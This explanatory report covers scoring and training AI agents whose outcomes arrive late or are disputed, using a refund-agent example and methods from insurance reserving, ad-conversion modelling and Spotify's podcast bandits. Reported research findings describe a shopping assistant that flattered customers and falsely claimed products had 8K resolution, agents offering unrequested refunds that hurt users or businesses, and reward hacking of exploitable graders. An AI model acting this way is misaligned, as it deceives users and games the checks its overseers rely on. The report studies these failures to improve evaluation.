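# Scoring AI agents when outcomes arrive late or are disputed

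## Why late and disputed outcomes make agents hard to score

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching records, writing code, answering customers or moving money. Developers score agents to find out how good they are and to train them to do better. Both are fairly easy when someone can check the work immediately, as with a sum or a game of chess. But much of the work that companies now give agents has results that arrive weeks after the agent has finished, and the people affected may disagree about what those results were.

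Customer returns are one example. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now sells customer service departments AI agents that handle returns, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). US retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of everything sold in 2025, worth $849.9 billion, and 19.3% of online sales, according to a retail trade body's estimates reported in Chain Store Age's *NRF* (2025). A study of automated graders, *trajectory-judge* (2026), lists what a retailer might require of a refund agent. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund rules for that item and confirm eligibility before paying a refund. It must then refund the exact amount authorised, or pass the case to a person if the customer is not eligible, and tell the customer only what it has found.

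Suppose a customer tells such an agent that the hinge on her $80 headphones is cracked. The agent follows every rule and refunds her immediately, on condition that she returns them. The dates and sums in this example are illustrative.

| Date | Event | Mark for the refund if graded that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent refunds $80 and closes the ticket | Right |
| 12 March | The parcel reaches the warehouse | Right, as far as anyone knows |
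| 16 March | An inspector blames the customer for the crack, and the retailer charges her the $80 again | Wrong |
| 20 March | The customer disputes the charge with her card issuer and sends a photograph | Unclear |
| 4 May | The card issuer finds for the customer | Right |

The agent did nothing after 2 March, yet its mark changed several times. A task's outcome is what finally happened because of it, not how the work looked at hand-in. The refund was an open task for nine weeks, meaning the agent had finished but nobody yet knew the outcome. Warehouses add to the wait because someone has to pick up, identify and sort each returned item, and no two come back in the same condition (PYMNTS, *AI Robots Are Ready for Whatever Shoppers Send Back*, 2026).

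Some developers use the word "outcome" more narrowly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines it as the state of the agent's environment at the end of a test run, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent checks, among other things, that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, the customer's identity is verified and the amount is no more than $100. The headphones refund would have passed all of these checks on 2 March, but the checks, though sensible, don't establish who cracked the hinge.

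### Late, ambiguous or in dispute

The headphones case mixes difficulties that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the outcome is late but not disputed. Everyone may agree that refunding a coat is right if it comes back unworn, but the coat hasn't arrived yet. The developer can wait for the parcel, or use earlier returns to estimate how the open ones will turn out. If neither is possible, the developer can use a surrogate, which is an early measurement used in place of an outcome not yet known, such as a customer's satisfaction rating or a postal scan showing that the parcel is on its way.

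Waiting for more evidence doesn't help when nobody has decided what counts as success. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in commercial use, describes a conversation in which the customer grew frustrated, the agent never gave a refund status, and the order it displayed came from the wrong merchant. The agent failed from the customer's point of view, but it did the only thing its instructions allowed. The order look-up kept coming back empty, and the rules then permitted only one reply, asking the customer to pick the order. *CARE* lists the case as no issue. A retailer that put the customer's experience first could reasonably list it as a failure, and more evidence about the conversation wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The remedy is a clearer criterion, preferably written down before the agent starts. Anthropic's practical test for a criterion is that two experts in the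 field, working independently, should reach the same verdict.

People with something at stake can disagree even when the criterion is clear. A retailer and a customer can both accept the rule "No refund for damage the customer caused" but disagree about whether the customer damaged the hinge. They might also agree on the facts but disagree about whether a hairline crack counts as damage. Retailers have some reason to be suspicious, since 9% of returns are fraudulent, according to an industry estimate cited by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Asking the parties again won't help much, because each knows which answer benefits them. The case needs a resolver, a person or body with the authority to decide, along with rules on evidence and on how to challenge the decision.

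### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

An agent's policy is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each available action, given what it has seen so far. In an agent built on a language model, the policy depends mostly on the model's numerical parameters, but also on the agent's instructions, memory and tools.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, and the training program assigns the attempt a number called the reward, then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains the calculation in one common method, group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides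 the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four get the same reward, the program cannot use them to improve the policy. A live returns desk does not naturally supply such groups, because the agent decides each customer's request only once.

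The reward can come from a test program, another model or a person. For deployed agents, it often arrives after the task is done. *Learning on the Job* (2026) distinguishes weak feedback, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved, from corrections, such as an expert review or a policy ruling that supplies the right answer.

Evaluation measures how good an agent is, whether or not anyone uses the result for training. The same score can serve as both evaluation and reward, but errors and delays do different damage in each role. A developer who overlooks this may work on the wrong problem.

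### What evaluation and reward can each tolerate

If a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad refund decisions and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, an agent that decides 80% of cases correctly will get a pass rate of 74% (0.9 × 0.8 from its good decisions, plus 0.1 × 0.2 from its bad ones). An agent that decides 70% correctly will get 66%. The grader is faulty as an evaluation because it understates both agents' accuracy and shrinks the ten-point gap between them to eight. It still works as a reward because good decisions receive higher rewards than bad ones on average, so training pushes the policy in the right direction.

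*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how grading errors affect training. The effect depends on the share of good work that the grader passes minus the share of bad work that it passes, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the difference is positive, errors slow learning. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the agent worse. The paper's training runs on Python programming tasks, with deliberately corrupted rewards, showed the same turning point.

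Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models on short programming problems, and inverted every test result for a random share of the groups of attempts. They corrupted only the reward, and evaluated the trained models with the uncorrupted tests. With 20% of groups inverted, the main model finished within one percentage point of its counterpart trained on clean results, and at 30% it lost about two points. The uncertainty is wider than these gaps; at 20%, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. From 40%, the damage was substantial. Gupta and Joshi cite a less robust model, a Llama model whose training collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, a level at which the theory predicts only slower progress.

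These results concern random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled arithmetic tasks that errors an agent can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, and that the overall error rate does little to reveal them. Gupta and Joshi report that in those experiments, a model ended up solving 0.6% of problems when the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean grader.

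A returns agent can earn good feedback by giving refunds, since customers like them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent that learns this from its memory of past cases and starts offering refunds that nobody requested. They gave leading models of 2025 such memories in 40 test cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action with the best past feedback even though it hurt the user or the business. The remembered scores were enough to cause this without any retraining.

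The developer may not notice if reward rises while correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this can happen and that the signals available during training are not, in general, enough to detect it. The paper adds audits, which are separate checks of whether the work was correct. For the returns agent, an audit would mean following a random sample of refunds through the inspection and any card dispute, including refunds that nobody has complained about.

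Delay roughly reverses this, causing more trouble for training than for evaluation. An evaluation can wait, because the ruling of 4 May still applies to the agent that acted in March. The main drawback is that the developer may have replaced that agent by then. Training is harder to postpone because the policy keeps changing before the reward arrives, so the current version ends up learning from the behaviour of an older one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) counts the policy updates between the version that produced an attempt and the version that learns from it. In its experiments, admitting older attempts slowed early learning on mathematics problems, most visibly when the limit was eight updates. A returns agent with daily updates would be 63 versions further on by the time of the card issuer's ruling. The mathematics results are a poor guide to the effect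 of a nine-week delay in commerce, and statistical corrections can keep stale attempts useful, but the problem is the same in kind. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did train agents on real outcomes by storing each attempt and filling in the reward afterwards, but their normal wait was one day.

### Two easy mistakes

One way to avoid the delay is to grade the work by how it looks when the agent hands it in. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. Then 200 people used the assistants to look for products that met a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement,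 and everyone rated the service again.

When first rated, the two versions of the assistant scored about the same, with 3.74 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once the buyers knew what they had bought, the first score dropped to 2.65 and the second was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. The version trained on immediate ratings had learned to please customers, and in one example it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Immediate ratings correlated with how well the purchase served the buyer for the assistant trained with hindsight, but they failed as a surrogate for the assistant trained on them, where there was no significant correlation.

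Appearances can also count against an agent, as in the *CARE* conversation. A surrogate may closely resemble an outcome. *Score agents on real outcomes*, a guide from Inngest, a company whose software runs agents, recommends asking whether the ticket was resolved rather than whether the answer looked good. That is an improvement, but the headphones ticket was resolved on 2 March, two weeks before the trouble began.

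The other easy mistake is to average only over tasks whose outcomes are already in. Quick outcomes may differ systematically from slow ones, so the average could misstate how the agent does on all its tasks. Counting a missing outcome as a failure is no safer. Inngest's sample code for an agent that diagnoses software faults records a zero if no fix ships within 30 days. The same rule at the returns desk would have scored the headphones refund as a failure at the start of April, a month before the card issuer upheld it.

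### Who has met these problems before

Liability insurers must estimate what last year's accidents will cost before all the claims are in, including claims for accidents that no one has reported yet. Their actuaries estimate the missing part from how claims arrived in earlier years. A developer with a thousand open refunds needs to make much the same calculation. Advertisers have a similar problem with shorter delays, because a purchase can follow a click by days and they have to decide what to bid for the next click in the meantime.

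Forecasters may wait years to learn whether an event happens, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate of its chances. Tournament organisers also had to stop contestants from adjusting their forecasts to suit the scoring. Proper scoring rules are designed to prevent this, because under them a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating a true belief. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, must eventually pay one side. The losing side has a financial reason to object, so the operator needs to set in advance who decides, what evidence they use, and what it costs to challenge the decision. Insurers face the same problem with contested claims, which can go to appraisers or ombudsmen.

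Agents that run something for months are also harder to score because many decisions contribute to each result. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated wholesale business, built for testing agents, in which customers who receive short deliveries cut their orders weeks later. Working out which earlier decision caused a later result is called credit assignment, and AI researchers have struggled with it since Marvin Minsky wrote about it in 1961.

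In one respect, the older procedures may not carry over to agents. An actuary's choice of estimation method doesn't change what last year's accidents will cost, but an agent in training changes with its reward. A method that estimates outcomes well in insurance could still teach an agent to produce whatever early signs the estimate relies on.

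## Liability insurance: estimating claims not yet reported

A liability insurer pays when a customer is legally responsible for injuring someone or damaging their property. Under an occurrence policy, it covers every incident in the policy period, however late the claim arrives, according to S&P Global's *US liability lines report significant adverse reserve development in 2024* (2025). A shopper who slips on a supermarket's wet floor in December might hire a lawyer in March and sue a year later. The supermarket's insurer still has to count the accident in that December's accounts, before it knows the accident happened.

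An insurer's accounts must show what it owes on accidents that have already happened, and next year's prices depend on the same figure. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Loss and Loss Adjustment Expense* (1979) acknowledges that nobody can value these liabilities precisely. The insurer sets aside a reserve for them, part of it for claims already on file and the rest for claims "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. Strictly, IBNR means accidents that nobody has reported yet, but actuaries often include expected growth in claims on file as well (Huggins Actuarial, *Understanding IBNR*). IBNR reserves already exceeded $100 million at a number of US insurers when Bornhuetter and Ferguson complained in *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972) that companies gave the subject too little time and talent.

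### The chain-ladder method

Actuaries sort past claims by the year of the accident and by how much time has passed since that year began. In this invented example, the figures are total reported claims in millions of dollars, and no claims arrive after 36 months.

| Accident year | At 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 180 | Not yet known |
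| Year 3 | 140 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The actuary first calculates the development factors, the ratios by which a total at one age should grow by a later age. Two years have figures at both 12 and 24 months, so the actuary adds up the figures at each age and divides the 24-month sum by the 12-month sum, which gives (150 + 180) ÷ (100 + 120) = 1.5. Only year 1 has reached 36 months, so the factor from 24 to 36 months is 165 ÷ 150 = 1.1.

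The actuary then multiplies each year's latest figure by the factors for the periods still to come. Year 2 should reach 180 × 1.1 = 198, and year 3 should reach 140 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 231. Subtracting the latest figures leaves 18 for year 2 and 91 for year 3, so the insurer needs 109 for claims not yet reported.

A developer could do the same with open refunds. Each row would be a week in which the agent paid refunds, each column would be the time since then, and each entry would be the number of those refunds found to be wrong so far. If that number usually grows by a factor of 1.65 between the third week and the ninth, 20 wrong refunds after three weeks suggest an eventual total of 33. The method estimates the total for the batch but doesn't identify the other 13. The total is enough for an evaluation, but a reward for each refund would require something like the statistical models of delay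 that advertisers fit to individual cases.

### Adding a prior expectation

The estimate of 231 for year 3 depends entirely on the 140 reported in the first 12 months. If 20 of that came from one freak accident, the chain ladder turns it into 33, as if similar accidents would be reported later. The multiplier is much larger in real liability insurance. *Increasing Inflation on Liability Insurance* (Lynch and Nibbelin, 2025) examines the filings of US insurers. At 2024 growth rates, total payments on occurrence policies in the "other liability" class would multiply by 8.9 between 12 and 60 months. A one-off $1 million payment in the first year would therefore add $8.9 million to the five-year estimate.

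Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method dampens this by using a prior expectation, typically the premiums for the year multiplied by the share that the insurer expected to pay out in claims. Suppose the prior for year 3 is 200. The development factors imply that 1 ÷ 1.65, or 60.6%, of a year's claims arrive within 12 months, leaving 39.4% to come. The actuary applies that 39.4% to the prior and adds the claims already reported:

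140 + (0.394 × 200) = 218.8, or about 219.

This equals a weighted average, with 60.6% of the weight on the chain-ladder estimate of 231 and 39.4% on the prior of 200. The freak accident now adds 20 to the estimate instead of 33. By 24 months the weight on the chain ladder would be 91%, so the prior matters less as evidence comes in.

The method is safer when early figures are sparse or erratic and the insurer has a reasonable basis for its prior. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended it for small and medium-sized insurers, and for areas without credible statistics, such as umbrella policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. An agent released last week with only 40 refunds on record has similarly sparse data.

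The drawback of Bornhuetter-Ferguson is that it responds more slowly when the prior is wrong. If claims for year 3 will eventually total 260 and arrive on the usual schedule, the insurer will have 157.6 on file at 12 months. The chain ladder then correctly estimates 260, while Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimates 236.

### Testing the estimates against later results

Both methods produce a single figure with no range. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error* (Mack, 1993) gives a standard error for the chain ladder, based on how much individual years' growth has varied around the average. In the example above, both years grew by a factor of exactly 1.5 between 12 and 24 months, so Mack's formula would give that step a standard error of zero, which two observations can't justify. If year 1 had grown by a factor of 1.4 and year 2 by 1.6, the estimated factor would be 1.51, and the estimate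 for year 3 at 24 months would be 211, with a standard error of 22. About three-fifths of that variance comes from ordinary randomness in year 3's growth, and the rest from uncertainty about the true factor.

The formula assumes that a year's expected growth depends only on its latest total, that accident years are independent of one another, and that the variance is proportional to the latest total. Mack later warned in *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) that the method relies on more assumptions than it appears to.

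Meyers (2019), in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, checked Mack's ranges against what happened. He took 200 tables like the one above from the statements US insurers filed for 1997, 50 each for commercial car insurance, personal car insurance, workers' compensation and other liability. Each table covered ten accident years, and filings up to 2006 supplied the missing figures. Meyers found where each actual total fell within its predicted range. If the ranges were right, a tenth of the totals would fall in each tenth of their range. His test statistic was the largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative shares. With 200 tables, a gap above 9.6 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

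The gap was 15.4 points for tables of incurred losses, which combine payments with claims adjusters' estimates for the claims on file. Too many totals landed near either end of their range, so the ranges were too narrow. For tables of payments alone, the gap was 23.1 points and the estimates tended to be too high. Faster settlement would produce that bias, because it raises the early payments that the old factors then multiply. Meyers got better results with a model that let the speed of settlement change. Other liability was the only one of the four classes to pass both tests on its own, although the threshold for 50 tables is more lenient, at 19.2 points.

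For one commercial car insurer in the sample, Mack's method gave a reasonable range for the ten-year total but a far too narrow one for accidents in 1990. The method estimated the total at $38.9 million, with a standard error of $1.1 million, and the outcome was $40.1 million. For the 1990 accidents, it estimated $4.167 million with a standard error of only $3,000, and the outcome was $112,000 higher. Those claims were eight years old in 1997 and had looked almost finished.

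Meyers's sample probably makes the method look better than it is. He chose insurers whose premiums and use of reinsurance had been fairly steady, because the models require stable operations and insurers are "always tinkering" with theirs.

### US liability claims since 2024

Other liability, the class that did best in Meyers's tests, has since given US insurers the most trouble. S&P Global calculated that in 2024 they raised their estimates for past accidents under occurrence policies in this class by $9.98 billion, compared with a median increase of about $2.6 billion a year from 2015 to 2023. The 2024 increase was 6.6% of the reserves they had been holding, according to Milliman's *U.S. casualty insurance 2024 financial results* (2025). Carrier Management (2026) reported that they added another $7.3 billion in 2025, more than half of it for accidents in 2021 to 2023. Only 14% was for the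 oldest accident years, compared with 78% of the 2021 increase. The estimates were therefore proving too low within a few years of the accidents, and old asbestos or pollution claims can't explain most of the shortfall.

Insurers' estimates for other kinds of cover were generally too high. In 2025, they lowered their estimates for past years by $18.7 billion across all lines of property and casualty insurance. Assured Research, an analysis firm quoted by Carrier Management, estimated that total reserves were $20.7 billion higher than necessary, despite a $12.5 billion shortfall in other liability. An insurer that looks only at its total could miss such a shortfall, just as a developer who averages an agent's results over easy and difficult refunds could miss poor results on the difficult ones.

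General liability insurers' claims and expenses fell to $114.70 for every $100 of premium in 2025, from $120.30 in 2024, according to the rating agency AM Best's figures in Insurance Journal's *AM Best Maintains Stable Outlook for US Commercial Lines Despite Concerns* (2026). Liability development factors also appear to be stabilizing, according to *AM Best* (2026), a news summary of another agency report. Assured Research found almost no shortfall for accidents in 2025, because insurers had started the year with more cautious estimates.

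An insurer's managers decide what reserve to book, so these shortfalls are an imperfect test of the chain ladder. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Persistent Adverse Reserve Development*, Milliman actuary Brian Brown lists management optimism among the causes. After large price rises, some managers found it hard to believe that results weren't improving. Brown also notes that actuaries often base the prior for a new year on the results of older years. If the estimates for those years keep rising, each new prior starts too low, which directly affects Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimates.

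### When claims stop arriving on the old schedule

Lynch and Nibbelin tested the factors more directly. For each calendar year, they compared insurers' actual payments on earlier accidents with the payments expected from development factors. These are their results for occurrence policies in other liability.

| Calendar year | Expected payments ($ billion) | Actual payments ($ billion) | Difference |
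|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.8 | 16.3 | −17.7% |
| 2021 | 19.0 | 15.9 | −16.2% |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 21.9 | +23.1% |
| 2023 | 21.0 | 25.4 | +21.0% |
| 2024 | 26.0 | 28.2 | +8.6% |

Total payments over the five years were only 4% above expectations, but the error in most years was far larger. The pandemic explains much of the swing. Claims piled up while the courts were slow, and an insurer could easily mistake the lull for an improvement. The insurer Everest added $1.23 billion to its other liability reserves in 2024, and its finance chief said the pandemic had helped mask the rising cost of its claims, S&P Global reported.

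Suppose year 3 in the invented table is still heading for 231, but a backlog means that only 110 has arrived by 12 months instead of 140. The chain-ladder estimate falls from 231 to 181.5, and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate falls less, from 219 to 189. Both drops are mistakes, because the accidents haven't changed. If a new online form brought claims in early, both estimates would wrongly rise.

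The pandemic swing came on top of a slower rise. The factor of 8.9 for growth between 12 and 60 months had been 4.3 in 2007. Lynch and Nibbelin estimate that rising inflation in claims, from all causes, added 27% to 34% to the losses that insurers booked in this class for accidents from 2015 to 2024. Their method can't identify the source of the increase. Many insurers blame "social inflation", meaning larger jury awards and more lawsuits, but attempts to measure it have produced widely differing results, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *CAS Research Introduces New Framework for Measuring Social Inflation*. Milliman also found signs that settlement was slowing, which would raise the factor by reducing the first-year payments that it multiplies.

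Both methods depend on future claims developing as past ones did. Frequent updates to an agent could break that assumption much faster than changes in a court system do. When a new version comes out every week and outcomes take nine weeks to arrive, the factors for the current version have to come from earlier versions, which may have treated customers differently.

Suppose 33 refunds in a typical week are wrong, and 20 of them are reported within three weeks. A new version makes just as many mistakes, but its reassuring messages lead some customers to wait longer before complaining, so only 15 are reported within three weeks. The chain ladder predicts 25 wrong refunds, and the new version appears to have cut errors by a quarter. Bornhuetter-Ferguson, with a prior of 33, predicts 28. If the developer rewarded the agent for a low estimate, training would favour the reassuring messages, because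 each complaint delayed past the third week would lower the chain-ladder estimate by 1.65 errors without preventing any.

Changes outside the agent can also make the estimates wrong. If the warehouse hires more inspectors in June, they'll find more wrong refunds in every open batch, whichever version of the agent paid them. This violates the assumption in Mack's formula that batches are independent. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* includes a test for such calendar effects. A developer can also compare expected and actual errors each week, as Lynch and Nibbelin did with payments. If the actual number stays above or below the expected number for several weeks, that is a sign that the factors are out of date. Brown advises insurers to analyze claims that go to court separately from those that don't, and it would make sense to separate disputed and undisputed refunds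 in the same way.

When an insurer knows how its practices have changed, it can correct the old figures before calculating the factors. The Berquist-Sherman techniques, described in Friedland's textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, restate past claims as if the insurer had always worked the way it does now. A developer who has just retrained an agent usually doesn't know whether customers will complain sooner or later than before. The developer can find out by randomly assigning requests to the old and new versions and comparing how errors accumulate in each group. That takes the full nine weeks, so a developer who updates weekly can do it only for occasional versions and must rely on a prior for the others.

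## Advertising and podcasts: learning before the outcome is in

An insurer can work with a chain-ladder total for a whole batch, but an online advertising company needs an estimate for each open case. Many advertisers pay only if someone who clicks on their ad then takes a specific action, usually buying a product. The industry calls this a conversion. The advertising company has to choose an ad while the web page is loading, so it must estimate the chance of a purchase in advance. If an advertiser pays $50 per purchase and 20% of clicks lead to one, a click is worth $10.

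The company makes these estimates with a model trained on past clicks. It wants to include recent clicks because campaigns and products keep changing, but the outcomes of those clicks are not yet known.

### Counting "no purchase yet" as a failure

Chapelle, a researcher at the advertising company Criteo, reported in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) that purchases could come up to a month after the ad. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues reported in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) that about 30% of purchases in the same data came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks.

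A simple model would count every click without a purchase as a failure. Suppose 20% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, after an average of seven days. If the delays follow the exponential curve that Chapelle assumed, only 12.6% of week-old clicks have led to a purchase. The simple model learns that rate, estimates the value of a $10 click at $6.32, and bids too little. Day-old clicks from a new campaign look far worse, at 2.7%, even if the campaign is just as good.

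The error is reversed when a decision counts as correct until someone reports a mistake, so recent decisions look better than they are. Suppose 20% of an agent's refunds are wrong, and the mistakes come to light on the same schedule. Yesterday's refunds would show an error rate of 2.7% and last month's would show 19.7%, so a new version of the agent that made mistakes at the same rate would at first seem better than the one it replaced.

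Yasui and colleagues estimated that a company would have to wait at least two weeks for outcomes to get about 90% of the labels right. Meanwhile, the model would have no training data from the newest campaigns, and new campaigns supplied 11.3% of the traffic in Chapelle's data.

The company also can't keep only the clicks whose outcomes it knows. Criteo's *Attribution models for Custom reports* gives 30 days after the click as the default period for crediting a sale to an ad. Among clicks less than 30 days old, the only known outcomes are purchases, so the success rate for those outcomes is 100%. Discarding unresolved cases does less harm when successes and failures become known at the same time, as in FutureWorld, which drops unresolved questions from training.

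### Chapelle's delay model

Chapelle's model predicts two numbers for each click from details such as the campaign. The first, p, is the chance that the click ever leads to a purchase. The second, r, is the daily rate at which purchases arrive, for clicks that do lead to one. Because the delay curve is exponential, this rate stays constant and the average delay is 1/r days. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) sets out the model in full.

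If t days have passed without a purchase, there are two explanations. The person may never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or may buy later, which has probability p·exp(−r·t). The probability of seeing nothing by time t is the sum:

1 − p + p·exp(−r·t)

If p = 0.2 and the average delay is seven days, then a fraction exp(−1) = 0.368 of eventual buyers will not yet have bought after seven days. The probability of having seen no purchase by then is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.368) = 0.874, of which 0.074 comes from people who will still buy. The chance of a later purchase is therefore 0.074 ÷ 0.874, or about 8%, down from 20% at the time of the click.

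| Days since the click | Clicks with a purchase so far | Chance that a click without a purchase will still lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 14 | 17.3% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 19.7% | 0.3% |

The company trains the model by searching for the settings that make its records most probable. A purchase after d days contributes p·r·exp(−r·d) to that probability, and a click without a purchase contributes the sum above. A click without a purchase barely affects the estimate of p after an hour, because almost nobody would have bought yet, but it counts almost fully as a failure after a month.

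No formula gives the best settings directly, so the search for them is slow, and an advertising company has to refit its model often. Safari and colleagues proposed fitting the simple model first and then correcting it for the share of purchases that should have arrived by each click's age. Yasui and colleagues reweighted the data instead. For week-old clicks in the example above, each click with a purchase would count as 1.58 clicks and each click without one as 0.92, which restores the true rate of 20%. The 1.58 is in effect a development factor. To learn the weights, they pretended the records had stopped at an earlier date and checked which purchases would have been missing. Their method beat the existing one on stored data and in a live test.

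The exponential curve is the weakest part of Chapelle's model. If half of all purchases take more than a day, a single exponential curve implies that 3% come within an hour and fewer than one in 10,000 after two weeks. The Criteo figures were 30% and 13%. Chapelle's model can fit these figures better than a single curve because it gives each click its own rate, and a mixture of fast and slow rates has a longer tail. But Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often don't follow any standard curve. If a model underestimates the delays, it will treat clicks without a purchase yet as failures too soon.

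Newer work relies less on a fixed curve. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) sorts purchases into buckets that end 1, 4, 8 and 12 days after the person first saw the ad, because most purchases in the Criteo dataset it uses came within a day and the rest were spread over 12 days. *TWICE* (2026) combines fresh results from a short window with late purchases to estimate the purchase rate over a longer window.

Researchers have also moved beyond a single yes-or-no outcome. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) deals with the value of sales, and *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with net conversions, where one delay follows another. This matters for agents because Chapelle's model assumes that a purchase is never reversed. The headphones refund went from right to wrong and back again, and a model that stopped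 updating after the first verdict would have learned the wrong answer.

### Predicting two months of listening from the first days

For an open click, Chapelle's model learns only from how much time has passed. Often there is more informative evidence before the outcome is known. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep returning to, and measures this by counting the days someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A show released last week has no 60-day results yet, but Spotify can already see which listeners have come back.

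*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify uses these early signs. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for the ones it picks. The paper's program starts with a forecast based on past shows, covering how much people usually listen on each of the 60 days, how widely shows differ, and how a show's early days relate to its later ones. As each day's listening data comes in, a statistical filter compares it with the forecast and revises the expected listening for the remaining days.

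This simplified version of the calculation uses invented figures. Suppose past shows averaged 1.5 days of listening per person in the first week and 3 days over the full 60. Across shows, the standard deviation was 0.25 days for the first-week average and 1 day for the 60-day average, and the correlation between the two averages was 0.8. A new show averages 1.8 days in its first week, 0.3 above the average for past shows. Taken at face value, that predicts an extra 0.3 × 0.8 × (1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.96 days over the full period, or 3.96 in total.

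But the early figure might be luck, particularly if the show has few listeners. If the standard deviation across individual listeners is 1 day, the filter multiplies the difference by 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 1/n), where n is the number of listeners.

| Listeners observed for a week | Share of the difference counted | Predicted days of listening over 60 days | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
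| 10 | 38% | 3.4 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 86% | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4.0 | 0.60 |

More listeners can't reduce the uncertainty below 0.60, because a show's first week doesn't fully determine the rest. Only later listening can do that.

The program then chooses what to recommend by Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws a random value from the filter's range of plausible values, and it recommends the show with the highest draw. This sends most listeners to the shows that are likely best, but it also sends some to uncertain shows, which provides evidence about how good those shows are.

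### Spotify's tests

Zhang and colleagues first ran simulations using real listening records for 200 shows. They compared their "impatient" program with one that waited for full 60-day results and one that used only whether people came back the next day. They measured regret, the listening lost by not always recommending the best show. The next-day program kept accumulating regret because next-day returns were a poor guide to long-term listening, and the waiting program did about as badly until day 60. The impatient program did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that received each 60-day result immediately.

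When an uninformative forecast replaced the one based on past shows, the impatient program lost its advantage and did about as well as the program that waited. In another simulation, a new show replaced the oldest of 60 every day, so waiting never helped. The impatient program had less than half the regret of either of the other two programs. Weekly updates to an agent would create the same problem.

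Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users on the part of its home page that suggests unfamiliar podcasts. Both versions ranked a show by the chance that the user would try it multiplied by the expected days of listening if they did. The control version estimated those days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and used a standard figure for newer shows. The new version estimated them with the filter. It ranked shows by its best estimate, without Thompson sampling's random draws, so the test is evidence only for the filter.

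For recently released shows, users tried nearly 30% more podcasts per recommendation, and 60-day listening per recommendation rose by more than 50%. Across all the shows on that part of the page, days of listening rose by 7% but users tried slightly fewer podcasts, so this version would have looked slightly worse if judged only by immediate results.

These figures are unusually good evidence because Spotify waited for the actual 60-day results before judging the test. But the large gains for new shows are partly due to a weak control, which had no information about how long people would keep listening to them. Also, a podcast, unlike an agent in training, doesn't change in response to the forecast.

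### The surrogate index

Forecasting an outcome is easier than finding out whether a change to an agent will improve that outcome. Customers who give high ratings may well place more orders, but raising ratings won't necessarily bring in more orders.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for estimating the long-term effect of an action from early measurements. It combines data from an experiment that assigns people to the action or a control group, but has recorded only early results, with older records that include both early results and final outcomes. The analyst uses the older records to derive a formula for predicting final outcomes from early results, then applies it to everyone in the experiment. The predicted outcome is called the surrogate index, and the difference between the two groups' averages on it is the estimated long-term effect.

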